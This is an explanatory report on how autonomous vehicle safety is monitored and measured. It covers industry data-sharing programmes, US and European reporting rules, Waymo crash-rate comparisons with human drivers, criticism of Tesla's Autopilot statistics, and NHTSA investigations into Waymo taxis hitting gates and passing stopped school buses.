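The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) is the closest equivalent to ASIAS for American roads. NHTSA, MITRE and a group of carmakers formed it in 2018, after a year studying how to adapt the aviation programme. MITRE's *Partnering to Advance Traffic Safety* (2025) lists eleven members: Honda, Ford, General Motors, Hyundai, Kia, Mazda, Mitsubishi, Nissan, Stellantis, Subaru and Toyota. The list does not include Tesla, Waymo or Zoox.

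The partnership studies driver assistance. For its January 2025 study, carmakers gave MITRE lists of the equipment on 98 million vehicles from model years 2015–2023. MITRE matched the vehicles with police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. Vehicles with automatic emergency braking had 49 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes. The reduction was 46 percent for model years 2015–2017 and 52 percent for 2021–2023, which suggests that the systems improved. Braking systems that also detect pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with people outside vehicles by only 9 percent.

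PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (August 2026) looked for conditions in which equipped vehicles make up an unusually large share of the crashes their systems should prevent. In front-to-rear crashes, these were wintry surfaces, curved roads and older drivers. Suppose 40 percent of all vehicles that hit the one in front had automatic braking, but 50 percent of those that did so on snow had it. The system might work less well on snow, or people with newer cars might drive more in winter. The researchers used control crashes to help separate such explanations, but they present the results as associations that need further study.

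They also could not tell whether a system was on when the vehicle crashed. A lane-keeping system that failed and one the driver had switched off look the same in an equipment list. The crash reports under NHTSA's order show whether a Level 2 system was engaged, but unlike the equipment lists, they leave out the millions of similar cars that did not crash.

| | ASIAS | PARTS |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediary | MITRE | MITRE |
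| Membership | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Main data from companies | Flight data and crews' safety reports | Equipment lists |
| Main data from elsewhere | Radar, weather and government safety databases | Police crash reports |
| Comparison with other members | Yes | Yes |
| Events without a crash | Yes | No |

PARTS follows ASIAS closely in its organisation but much less in its data. In aviation terms, it does occurrence reporting on a very large scale. It has begun to use some vehicle data. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment* measured exposure by combining mileage from telematics, the data that cars transmit, with mileage from dealers. In 2025 MITRE said the members were exploring wider use of telematics.

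The government has limited control over the partnership. NHTSA's web page *PARTS* explains that the Department of Transportation pays for everything, but every decision needs the agreement of all members, and NHTSA has one vote. Any member can therefore block a study it expects to be embarrassing. NHTSA sees only combined results, while each carmaker also receives a private comparison of its own vehicles with the average, which it can use to find a weakness without telling the regulator.

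The August study required each vehicle class it analysed to include models from at least three carmakers, to protect members' identities. This would work less well for robotaxis, because there are so few companies and their fleets differ so much in size. Suppose Company A drives 90 million miles and has 180 hard-braking events, and B and C each drive 5 million miles and have 20 events. The combined rate of 2.2 per million miles would roughly reveal A's rate of 2.0 and hide that B and C each had a rate of 4.0.

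A common format would be useful even if the results could not be anonymous. MITRE's *Collaborate for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) invited companies to develop one for sharing safety performance data, along with a way to present evidence that a vehicle obeys traffic rules.

### Proposals in the United States

In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme, the ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program (AV STEP). Companies would have submitted independent assessments of their safety processes and reported regularly on their operations. In return, they could have obtained exemptions more easily from vehicle standards written for human drivers. NHTSA would have published some of the information.

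The proposal appears to have stalled. NHTSA announced a package of measures on automated vehicles on 30 July 2026, and neither Hunton (2026), a law firm's account of it, nor Mondaq (2026) mentions a final AV STEP rule. The package included an exemption that lets Zoox deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years. NHTSA can change the conditions of Zoox's operation as the technology develops (Hunton, 2026), so the exemption exchanges permission for oversight much as AV STEP would, but for only one company.

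Eight days earlier, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had written to Congress about the next highway bill, asking for mandatory safety management systems and "national data-sharing initiatives". A safety management system is a company's formal process for finding hazards, making someone responsible for each and checking that the remedy worked. Requiring one by law would make it harder for a company to collect warning signs and ignore them. The passage Mondaq quotes does not specify which data companies would share, with whom, or whether the public would see them.

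The same letter asked Congress to lift limits on deployment and create a voluntary pilot programme that could override state laws. Depending on how Congress wrote it, the programme could weaken California's reporting rules before a federal replacement existed. The Congressional Research Service (2026) also lists changing the reporting requirements for automated vehicles as an option for Congress.

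Congress has not acted on the data-sharing request, which was made in a letter and has not been written into a bill. A House committee approved a highway bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, in May 2026, but the full House never voted on it. The current law was due to expire on 11 December, and with less than two weeks left, Land Line expected another extension and negotiations in the new Congress in 2027 (*Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?*, 2026). Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair the committee, has said he will not start from scratch, according to Streetsblog USA's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026).

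ASCEND is further along because it needs no new law. NHTSA announced this consortium in the July package with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, an affiliate of the engineering society SAE. It has $5 million over three years to gather data for the first national performance standards for automated vehicles. That is about $1.7 million a year, less than NHTSA thinks companies spend on their crash reports.

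The consortium could help produce the shared limits that vehicle monitoring lacks. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, says the agency wants to define "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them, and to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends. A test of how a vehicle should respond to a school bus, for example, could also supply a limit for checking telemetry. But a company can pass a test before sale without sharing data on its fleet afterwards. Nothing announced so far commits ASCEND's members to continuous sharing.

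Hunton advises companies to see the consortium as their chance to define the standards. The companies' expertise is necessary, but they also have an interest in setting limits their vehicles already meet. A truckers' association quoted in Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026) had warned in March against relying on "unverified assurances from industry".

NHTSA is also updating its guidance on automated vehicles for the first time since 2017 and plans to cover safety management systems. Guidance could describe good monitoring in detail, but companies would be free to ignore it.

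### Monitoring duties in the EU, the UK and the UN

Unlike the US crash order, European rules make monitoring itself a duty.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles. The manufacturer must monitor its vehicles in service and tell the authorities without delay about critical occurrences, which are broadly collisions that cause injury or serious damage while the system is on. It has a month to report certain other safety problems that it must fix. Once a year, it must also report to the authority that approved the vehicle on whether the system performs as well as predicted in the assessment before sale.

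The EU's list of occurrences includes driving outside the operational design domain (ODD) and failing to reach a safe state when necessary. A vehicle can do either without hitting anything, and an ODD exit is effectively what flight data monitoring calls an exceedance. But the EU receives the manufacturer's account of these events rather than the telemetry, so it depends on the manufacturer to detect them.

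The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves most of the detail to later regulations. It lets the government require companies to collect and share information, and makes it an offence to withhold safety information or give false safety information. The government must monitor how authorised vehicles perform and publish its conclusions every year. The Act also provides for inspectors to investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame, much as air accident investigators do.

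A United Nations working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026 and sent it to WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, for a vote planned for June. The draft requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, monitor their vehicles and report to the approval authority. If WP.29 adopts it, countries that apply UN vehicle regulations could use the same reporting system instead of each designing its own.

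| | What companies report | When | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Critical occurrences, other listed safety problems, performance in service | Without delay, within a month and yearly, respectively | Approval and market surveillance authorities and the European Commission; the yearly report goes to the approving authority | In force since 2022 |
| UK | Information that regulations and authorisations will specify | Still to be set | The government, which must publish yearly conclusions | Act passed in 2024; in 2025 the government planned full implementation for the second half of 2027 |
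| UN | Serious occurrences and regular results of monitoring | Soon after serious occurrences, and periodically | The approval authority | Vote planned for June 2026; even if WP.29 adopted the draft then, it would take effect only in about January 2027 |

EU reports go to authorities rather than to the public, so a researcher may find it easier to study a driverless taxi's crashes in Texas than a shuttle's in Germany. But if the German shuttle leaves its ODD and nobody is hurt, the manufacturer must include the event in its yearly report. NHTSA's crash order would not require a report of the same event in Texas.

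## What do the data show about crash risk compared with human drivers?

Per mile, Waymo's driverless taxis have been in about two-thirds fewer crashes than human drivers in the same urban areas, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. The gap is too large to be due to chance, and researchers have found large gaps with several methods. There is much less evidence about deaths, because fatal crashes are rare, and very little about other robotaxi companies. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Waymo was the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily published its driverless mileage.

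### How to build a comparison

Researchers count crashes from the reports that companies file under NHTSA's order and get the number of miles driven from the operator. They compare the resulting crash rate with a human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers in similar conditions, which is the hardest part to get right.

The human benchmark should come from the same places and kinds of road where the automated vehicles drive. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, used only the counties where Waymo operated. They left out freeways, which Waymo's driverless taxis did not yet use, and counted only passenger vehicles. Human drivers had 5.86 police-reported crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 3.39 in Los Angeles, so using a benchmark from the wrong city could create or hide a large difference. These rates count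 every vehicle involved in a crash, whoever caused it.

The human benchmark must also cover crashes of the same severity as the automated-vehicle data. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, while human drivers often report nothing. Kusano and colleagues cite an estimate that 60 percent of crashes that only damage property and 32 percent of those that injure someone go unreported to the police. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the police-reported rate by the share of crashes reported. In Phoenix, human drivers had 1.24 police-reported injury crashes per million miles. If that is 68 percent of the total, the true rate is 1.24 ÷ 0.68, or about 1.8 per million miles.

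The correction to police data works badly for minor contacts. For crashes with any damage in San Francisco, adjusted police data give a human rate of 10.5 per million miles, but a study of ride-hail cars fitted with sensors found 64.9. An automated fleet with 30 such crashes per million miles would have nearly three times the human rate by the first benchmark and less than half by the second. Kusano and colleagues call their comparisons for these crashes inconclusive. The findings on police-reported crashes, injuries and air bags are more reliable.

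### Waymo's own studies

Everyone who wrote the 2023 study worked for Waymo. It covered 7.1 million miles without a human driver, up to October 2023, and found 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers had. When Waymo (2023) first announced the results, the reductions were 85 and 57 percent. At the human rate, the fleet would have had about 20 injury crashes. It had about four, so one more would have lowered the 80 percent reduction by about five percentage points.

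Later figures are based on more driving. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes Waymo's analysis of 44 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco, and a December 2025 copy of Waymo's safety web page has results for cyclists and motorcyclists. Some crash counts in the table are calculated from published rates or percentages. The 95% ranges are simple calculations that account for random variation in the number of Waymo crashes but treat the human benchmark as exact.

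| Data | Kind of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected at human rate | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million miles, to October 2023 | Police-reported | 15 | 33 | 55% | 26–75% |
| 7.1 million miles, to October 2023 | Any reported injury | 4 | 20 | 80% | 49–95% |
| 44 million miles, to December 2024 | Air bag went off | 13 | 78 | 83% | 71–91% |
| Web page of December 2025 | Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
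| Web page of December 2025 | Injury crash with a motorcycle | 8 | 44 | 82% | 64–92% |

The ranges became narrower as the fleet drove further, and even the least favourable end of each is well below the human rate.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by largely the same team, covers 56.7 million miles and divides the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, as Jang (2026) notes in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*. This matters because intersection crashes are often severe, whereas a lower total could come mostly from avoiding scrapes in slow traffic.

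The most recent mileage figures come from Waymo's own announcements. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites 170.7 million driverless miles by December 2025 and 200 million by February 2026. On its December 2025 web page, Waymo reported 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or worse per million miles, against a human benchmark of 0.21. Over 100 million miles, that would be one such crash instead of 21. The difference is large, but its exact size depends on a handful of crashes.

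### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that car insurers fund, did its own count in a preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The paper started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, which came to 977 incidents after duplicates were merged. It excluded incidents off public roads, those in which a person was driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. It also excluded two with unusable narratives, which left 736 crashes from all companies.

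The researchers then read every narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police about the same crash in an ordinary car. They ignored costly damage to sensors, since a light knock can disable a robotaxi that would otherwise drive away. They counted every crash in which an air bag went off. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

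They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 of the 736 crashes, and 64 of those 159 involved a Waymo with no driver. Those 64 crashes, over about 50 million miles, give a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The Waymo rate was 68 percent lower (95% confidence interval 60 to 75 percent), and 81 percent lower for crashes with a known injury.

The results varied by area. The ranges below are calculated in the same way as those for Waymo's own studies.

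| Urban area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Expected at human rate | Difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 131 | 76% lower | 66–84% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 38 | 35% lower | 4–58% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 21 | 71% lower | 37–89% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 3% higher | from 87% lower to almost four times as high |

Austin's figure is nearly meaningless, because one crash more or less would change it by half. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that the smaller gap in San Francisco may reflect inconsistent police reporting. The choice of area probably matters too. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and got a human rate of 2.40 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's researchers used San Francisco county alone and got 5.86.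 Compared with the county rate, the same 25 crashes would make Waymo's rate 73 percent lower instead of 35 percent. The county is the closer match because Waymo's taxis drove mainly in the city, although the county rate comes from 2022 alone.

The overall result does not depend on how the areas are combined. Most of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, while Los Angeles had the second-largest share of the human miles. Weighting each area's human rate by Waymo's mileage there gives a reduction of 67 percent.

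Waymo's apparent advantage over human drivers depends heavily on which crashes the researchers excluded. Its driverless cars had 372 of the 736 crashes in the sample, or 7.4 per million miles. If all 372 were counted, Waymo's crash rate would look 83 percent higher than that of human drivers instead of 68 percent lower. Some crashes do have to be excluded, because most of the 372 were contacts that human drivers would never have reported.

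The researchers counted 64 reportable crashes for Waymo. Matching the human rate would have taken 203, so they would have had to wrongly reject 139 of the 308 crashes they excluded. The federal data allow a partial check. Across all companies, they mention some police involvement in 16 percent of the crashes that the researchers judged not reportable. If the same share applies to Waymo's driverless crashes and all of those are counted, the total rises to about 113, which is still 44 percent below the human rate. The researchers also cautiously included every "maybe" in the 64. With only the definite cases, Waymo would have had 25 crashes, 88 percent fewer than expected.

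Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 percent less often, but the interval just includes no difference. This is some evidence against the worry that robotaxis brake so unpredictably that other people hit them. Only three crashes involved cyclists, too few for a precise comparison. That is slightly above the human rate, but the interval runs from 62 percent lower to nearly four times as high. Waymo's larger data set, with about nine injury crashes against 65 expected, is much better evidence on cyclists, even though it comes from the company.

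### Insurance claims

Insurance claims don't depend on what people report to the police, since anyone who wants compensation has a reason to file one. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* summarises two studies of Waymo's claims. The first covers 3.8 million miles and found substantial reductions compared with human drivers insured in the same postal areas. The second, which Waymo published, covers 25.3 million miles.

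| Compared with | Property-damage claims | Bodily-injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All human drivers | 88% fewer | 92% fewer |
| Human drivers of the newest cars | 86% fewer | 90% fewer |

The second row shows that little of the gap is due to Waymo's vehicles being newer and better equipped than the average car, although newer cars do produce fewer claims.

These reductions are larger than the 68 percent that IIHS found, but the two results are compatible. The larger reductions are based on third-party liability claims, which people make against whoever they hold responsible. If a van hits a stationary robotaxi from behind, IIHS counts the robotaxi as involved, but Waymo's insurer probably has nothing to pay. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was the striking vehicle in only 11 of the 64 crashes. Liability claims therefore come closer to measuring the crashes a company was liable for.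 However, people may file claims months after a crash, and outsiders can rarely get the data.

### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

From 2018 to 2023, Tesla published quarterly figures for the average distance between crashes with and without Autopilot, its Level 2 system. It counted a crash when an air bag or another active restraint went off. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) describes these reports as the only national source of crash rates for Level 2 systems.

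In the last quarter of 2021, by Tesla's revised figures, its cars had 23 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot on and 66 without it, a difference of 65 percent. But until November 2022, drivers used the system almost exclusively on freeways, where there are no junctions or pedestrians. Suppose that a car has 20 crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 100 on other roads, whether or not Autopilot is on. If 95 percent of Autopilot miles and 40 percent of other miles are on freeways, the rates are

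with Autopilot = 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 100 = 24

without Autopilot = 0.40 × 20 + 0.60 × 100 = 68

With these numbers, which are invented to resemble Tesla's, Autopilot would look 65 percent safer even though it made no difference. The example shows only that road type could explain the gap. To show how much of the gap road type does explain, Tesla would have to publish its figures by road type.

Goodall mainly criticizes a change Tesla made in January 2023. Tesla had previously split driving without Autopilot into two groups, according to whether active safety features such as automatic emergency braking were on. After the change, it reported a single figure and revised past quarters to match.

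| Crashes per 100 million miles, first quarter of 2021 | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| With Autopilot | 23.9 | 21.6 |
| Without Autopilot, safety features on | 48.8 | |
| Without Autopilot, safety features off | 102.2 | |
| All driving without Autopilot | | 101.6 |

The combined figure is almost the same as the old one for cars with the safety features off, even though most drivers probably leave them on. Automatic emergency braking in a Tesla turns on at the start of every drive, and an earlier survey of several makes found 93 percent of such systems turned on. This suggests a combined rate near 49, about twice the Autopilot rate, but Tesla's revised figure is nearly five times the Autopilot rate.

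Other quarters are just as odd. In early 2020, the combined rate makes sense only if people drove about six times as far with the safety features off as with them on. In 8 of the 11 quarters that Goodall could compare, the combined rate was higher than both old rates. An average of the two could not be higher than both unless Tesla also changed the underlying crash or mileage counts.

Tesla explained in a footnote that it had found events in which no restraint had deployed, crashes it had counted twice, and invalid or duplicated mileage records. These corrections could easily account for the small changes in the Autopilot rates, which fell by an average of 3.6 percent, but they don't explain why the other driving looks so much like driving with the safety features off. Goodall considers whether Tesla used an unusual definition of "safety features on" or left out some data, and concludes that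 nobody can tell without more information from the company.

Even perfect figures would not show how safely the software drives alone, because they also reflect how well its drivers supervise it.

### What can a record of zero injuries show?

Tesla has reportedly claimed 3.11 million driverless miles without an injury. The claim is unconfirmed, but it illustrates how new fleets often have a clean record at first. Similarly, in *Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system*, Victor, Kusano and colleagues found no reported injuries in Waymo's first million driverless miles.

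If injury crashes happen independently at a true rate of r per million miles, the chance of having none in m million miles is

chance of zero = e^(−r × m)

The chance of a clean record falls to 5 percent when r × m is about 3. With m = 3.11, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record, called the upper 95% confidence limit, is 3 ÷ 3.11, or 0.96 per million miles. The table applies the formula to several rates from the IIHS study.

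| If the fleet's true rate were that of | Rate per million miles | Expected in 3.11 million miles | Chance of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, injury crashes | 1.49 | 4.6 | 1% |
| Waymo, injury crashes | 0.28 | 0.9 | 42% |
| Human drivers, fatal crashes | 0.022 | 0.07 | 93% |

A fleet as dangerous as the average human driver would probably have injured somebody by then. If the claim is accurate and the conditions are comparable, the fleet's true injury rate is likely to be at least a third below the human rate. The record can't show that the fleet is as safe as Waymo's, since a fleet with three times Waymo's injury rate would have a 7 percent chance of injuring nobody.

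A company that counts only people taken to hospital is more likely to report zero injuries than one that also counts minor injuries, as IIHS did. Zero is also weaker evidence than the formula implies if the company published its record while it was clean and would have stayed silent after an injury. Waymo had no injuries in its first million miles, which was compatible with a rate of up to 3 per million miles, twice the human average. By 50 million miles, its cars had been in 14 injury crashes by IIHS's count.

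The absence of fatal crashes over 3.11 million miles provides almost no evidence about the fleet's fatal crash rate. Human drivers are in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles on these roads, so average human drivers would probably also have had none over that distance. The upper limit for the fleet's rate is 0.96 fatal crashes per million miles, about 44 times the human rate.

Waymo's 50 million miles were too few to show whether its fatal crash rate was below the human rate. They included no fatal crashes, but at the human rate only 1.1 would be expected, and the chance of none would be one in three. A fleet would have to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below the human one. One or two deaths would make the required distance much longer. A fleet with two fatal crashes in 200 million miles, against 4.4 expected, could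 have a true rate anywhere from 95% below the human rate to 64% above it.

Waymo's low rate of serious injuries is a reason to expect fewer deaths too, but it doesn't guarantee fewer deaths. Kusano and colleagues point out that severe crashes often have different characteristics from mild ones. A system could avoid nearly all the common collisions and still have a rare fault that kills people.

### Objections and replies

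Waymo chooses where its taxis drive and keeps them out of heavy rain and thick fog. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of the human crashes. If Waymo drives mostly on slow streets, its crashes should be milder for that reason alone. The researchers excluded freeways from the human figures but could not match the remaining roads by speed limit or time of day, because nobody publishes mileage in that form. Waymo may also do more of its driving at night, which would bias the comparison against it, since 41 percent of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent for human drivers. The insurance studies, which compared drivers in the same postal areas, also found large reductions. Waymo's choice of roads probably explains part of its advantage, but it is unclear how much.

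Phoenix has a similar but smaller problem. Arizona's threshold for reporting damage to the police was $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas. Human drivers in Phoenix may therefore have reported more minor crashes, which would make Waymo look better in the area where it drove the most.

The IIHS study partly addresses the complaint that Waymo's employees wrote most of the research. Streetsblog USA reported that Waymo welcomed it as confirmation of its own results. But the study is not fully independent. Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the crash narratives, and two of the three IIHS authors had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. The mileage would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion, because with 64 crashes, Waymo would match the human rate only if its cars had driven 16 million miles instead of the 50 million it claimed. The narratives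 are a more realistic concern, since a company can make a crash sound milder than it was.

Empty vehicles affect the injury figures more than the crash figures. A human-driven car always has somebody in it, but 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved a taxi with nobody on board. Six of those 31 involved an injury or an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with passengers. If crashes of empty taxis had led to these outcomes as often as crashes of occupied ones, the rate of such crashes would have been 66 percent below the human rate instead of 75 percent. Jang, who compares the share of crashes that cause injuries rather than the rate per mile, attributes about 42 percent of the apparent difference in severity to empty vehicles. Teoh and colleagues reply that having fewer people at risk may be a real benefit. They add that robotaxis could cancel out that benefit by adding traffic,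 which driving around empty tends to do.

Software changes are harder to account for. A crash rate calculated over four years averages many software versions, some of which are no longer on the road, so a good average could hide a bad update. In the IIHS data, Waymo's rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but the 2023 rate is based on only 16 crashes, so chance could explain the drop.

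This objection weakens for ordinary crashes as the fleet grows. Waymo's announcements imply that it was driving about half a million miles a day or more in early 2026. At its old rate, it would have about 19 police-reportable crashes a month, and an update that doubled the rate would raise this to 38, which would be easy to notice. Fatal crashes would still be too rare to test this way. At the human rate, a fleet that size would have one every three months, so the company might replace an update before anyone could measure its effect on deaths.

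None of this evidence carries over to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco when Waymo and Cruise were both running driverless cars there under the same kind of permit. Waymo's rate was below that of human ride-hail drivers, and Cruise's was well above it. The samples were small, at about a million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise.

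Critics also argue that the average human driver is too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A sober and attentive driver would have a lower crash rate, and these studies don't compare Waymo with such a driver. The average is still the right comparison for predicting whether replacing ordinary traffic with robotaxis would reduce crashes, because the robotaxis would replace drunk drivers too. It is of little use for deciding whether a particular fault is acceptable. If a fleet crashes 68 percent less often than people do but regularly fails to stop for school buses, the company should still fix that fault.

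## Which safety problems did the reports catch, and which did they miss?

The federal crash reports helped NHTSA notice that Waymo's driverless taxis were hitting gates and chains. But the agency learned from the news that the taxis had begun driving past stopped school buses. The taxis hit nothing in these incidents, so Waymo didn't have to report them. Crash reports can also miss speeding near schools and blocking ambulances, since neither has to involve a crash.

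| Problem | First dated event | What alerted NHTSA | NHTSA's first formal step | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo taxis hitting gates and chains | 4 December 2022 | Mandatory crash reports | Investigation, 13 May 2024 | Software update, complete on 26 December 2024 |
| Waymo taxis passing stopped school buses | 22 September 2025, by Waymo's account | A news report | Investigation, 17 October 2025 | Software update, complete on 17 November 2025, but more passes followed |
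| Driverless vehicles interfering with first responders | Not published | Not published | Letter to the industry, 8 July 2026 | Meetings with developers |
| Tesla robotaxis allegedly speeding in school zones | Not published | A petition citing three videos | Review of the petition, 9 October 2026 | Decision due by about 21 January 2027 |

### From a first signal to a recall

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation usually begins with a preliminary evaluation, in which it collects reports of similar incidents and sends the manufacturer questions. A manufacturer that does not answer fully risks a fine. A manufacturer whose vehicles have a safety defect must recall them, which means telling NHTSA what is wrong and providing a remedy. NHTSA can later open a recall query to check whether the remedy worked. The public can also petition the agency to investigate a suspected defect.

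NHTSA can ask for much more than the crash order requires. *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) asked Waymo for its vehicles' monthly mileage in each area and how the company checks that they obey traffic laws. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked for the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, how Waymo first learned of each incident, and video of incidents that the order did not cover. The answers would give NHTSA much of the information that an airline's analysts use. But the agency sends such requests only after it suspects a problem, so it still needs another source to alert it.

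### Gates and chains

NHTSA opened its investigation of Waymo on 13 May 2024, after counting 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes. In *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024), the document that opened the case, the agency says the crash reports came in under the order and lists 18 report numbers. It found the other incidents through public sources, including taxis driving in the opposing lane near oncoming traffic. In some cases the system had switched off moments before the incident while a test driver was supervising, a situation the order's 30-second window covers.

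The order worked well here because it required companies to report even minor collisions, which let NHTSA see a pattern. None of the collisions with gates and chains injured anyone, and a taxi that hits a chain across a driveway would rarely make the news. Companies must still report single-vehicle crashes like these under the 2025 version.

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo told NHTSA that when the investigation began, it had already identified these collisions as an area for improvement and was working on updates. NHTSA had cited seven collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo gave the agency information about nine more. Waymo released the main update on 7 November 2024 and finished installing it on 26 December, almost 25 months after the first collision and seven and a half months after NHTSA opened the investigation.

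NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025 without further action, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). By then it had 367 reports about all the behaviour under investigation, including 109 of crashes, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators* on the complaints site CarComplaints. The other 258 reports, or 70 percent, involved no crash. Several reports can describe the same incident, but the crash order alone would evidently have given NHTSA only a small part of this information.

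Waymo claimed that the November release "significantly reduced the likelihood" of hitting gates and chains, but its recall report gives no collision rates from before or after it. The last of the nine additional collisions happened on 11 December 2024, while the release was being installed, and the report doesn't specify whether that taxi had the new software. NHTSA's decision to close the case is some evidence that the remedy worked, but outsiders can't confirm that from these figures.

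In June 2026 Waymo told NHTSA that it was recalling 3,871 driving systems because they might enter closed freeway construction zones. The 2024 investigation had also covered taxis that drove into construction zones. The 2026 recall doesn't show that the earlier remedy failed, because the gate recall concerned a different fault and Waymo had since begun driving on freeways.

An exceedance rule that flags late, hard braking could have caught some of the gate problem before a collision. If a taxi detected a chain late and braked hard enough to stop just short of it, the log would record the braking even though there was no crash to report. Waymo attributed the collisions partly to how its system detected the barriers and partly to how it responded to them. The rule would mainly help with the second fault, because the log leaves out barriers that the system never detected.

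### Stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a stopped school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus, then drove around its front and down the other side, passing near children who were getting off. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that a local station, WXIA-TV, aired video that month of a Waymo driving around a school bus.

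NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), it cited one media report and no crashes. The agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before, partly because Waymo's vehicles were driving about two million miles a week. This inference was sensible, but the agency had received no reports under its crash-reporting order that could test it.

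Waymo had also noticed the problem in its own data. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), it told NHTSA that its field monitoring had found an event on 22 September in which a taxi slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then proceeded too early. The report gives no location, so this may or may not be the Atlanta event. In October, Waymo's engineers analysed a rise in the rate at which its taxis passed buses with extended stop arms and found a cause.

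Waymo had designed its software to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a taxi that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on.

This is very close to flight data monitoring. Waymo had defined an event, tracked its rate, noticed a rise and traced it to a software change. But it had no duty to tell NHTSA about the rise. NHTSA opened its investigation in the same month as the engineers' analysis, so it is unclear how quickly Waymo would have acted without outside pressure.

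On 30 October Waymo's field safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule. The company installed it on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first event it acknowledged. It filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Waymo knew of 12 related police citations, all for events between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

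A third source of evidence was the cameras that the Austin school district installed on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A contractor's software flags possible violations, and its staff check the video. District police then review it and mail a citation to the vehicle's owner, as an officer explained in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The system is effectively an exceedance monitor for other vehicles. It applies the same rule at every stop and does not depend on what the taxi's own sensors detected.

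Waymo's explanation also may not account for all the passes the districts counted. Waymo blamed a release that reached most of its fleet only in mid-September, but Austin's count begins with the first week of classes in August, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine passes since May, as Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. Any passes before mid-September probably had a different cause, which the correction might not have addressed.

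### The passes that continued after the fix

In a letter of 20 November, Austin's lawyers counted five violations since 5 November, when Waymo had told the district that the updates were in place. Some of those taxis may not have had the new software yet, but that can't explain the later violations. Austin reported its 20th citation of the school year on 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). More violations followed on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January.

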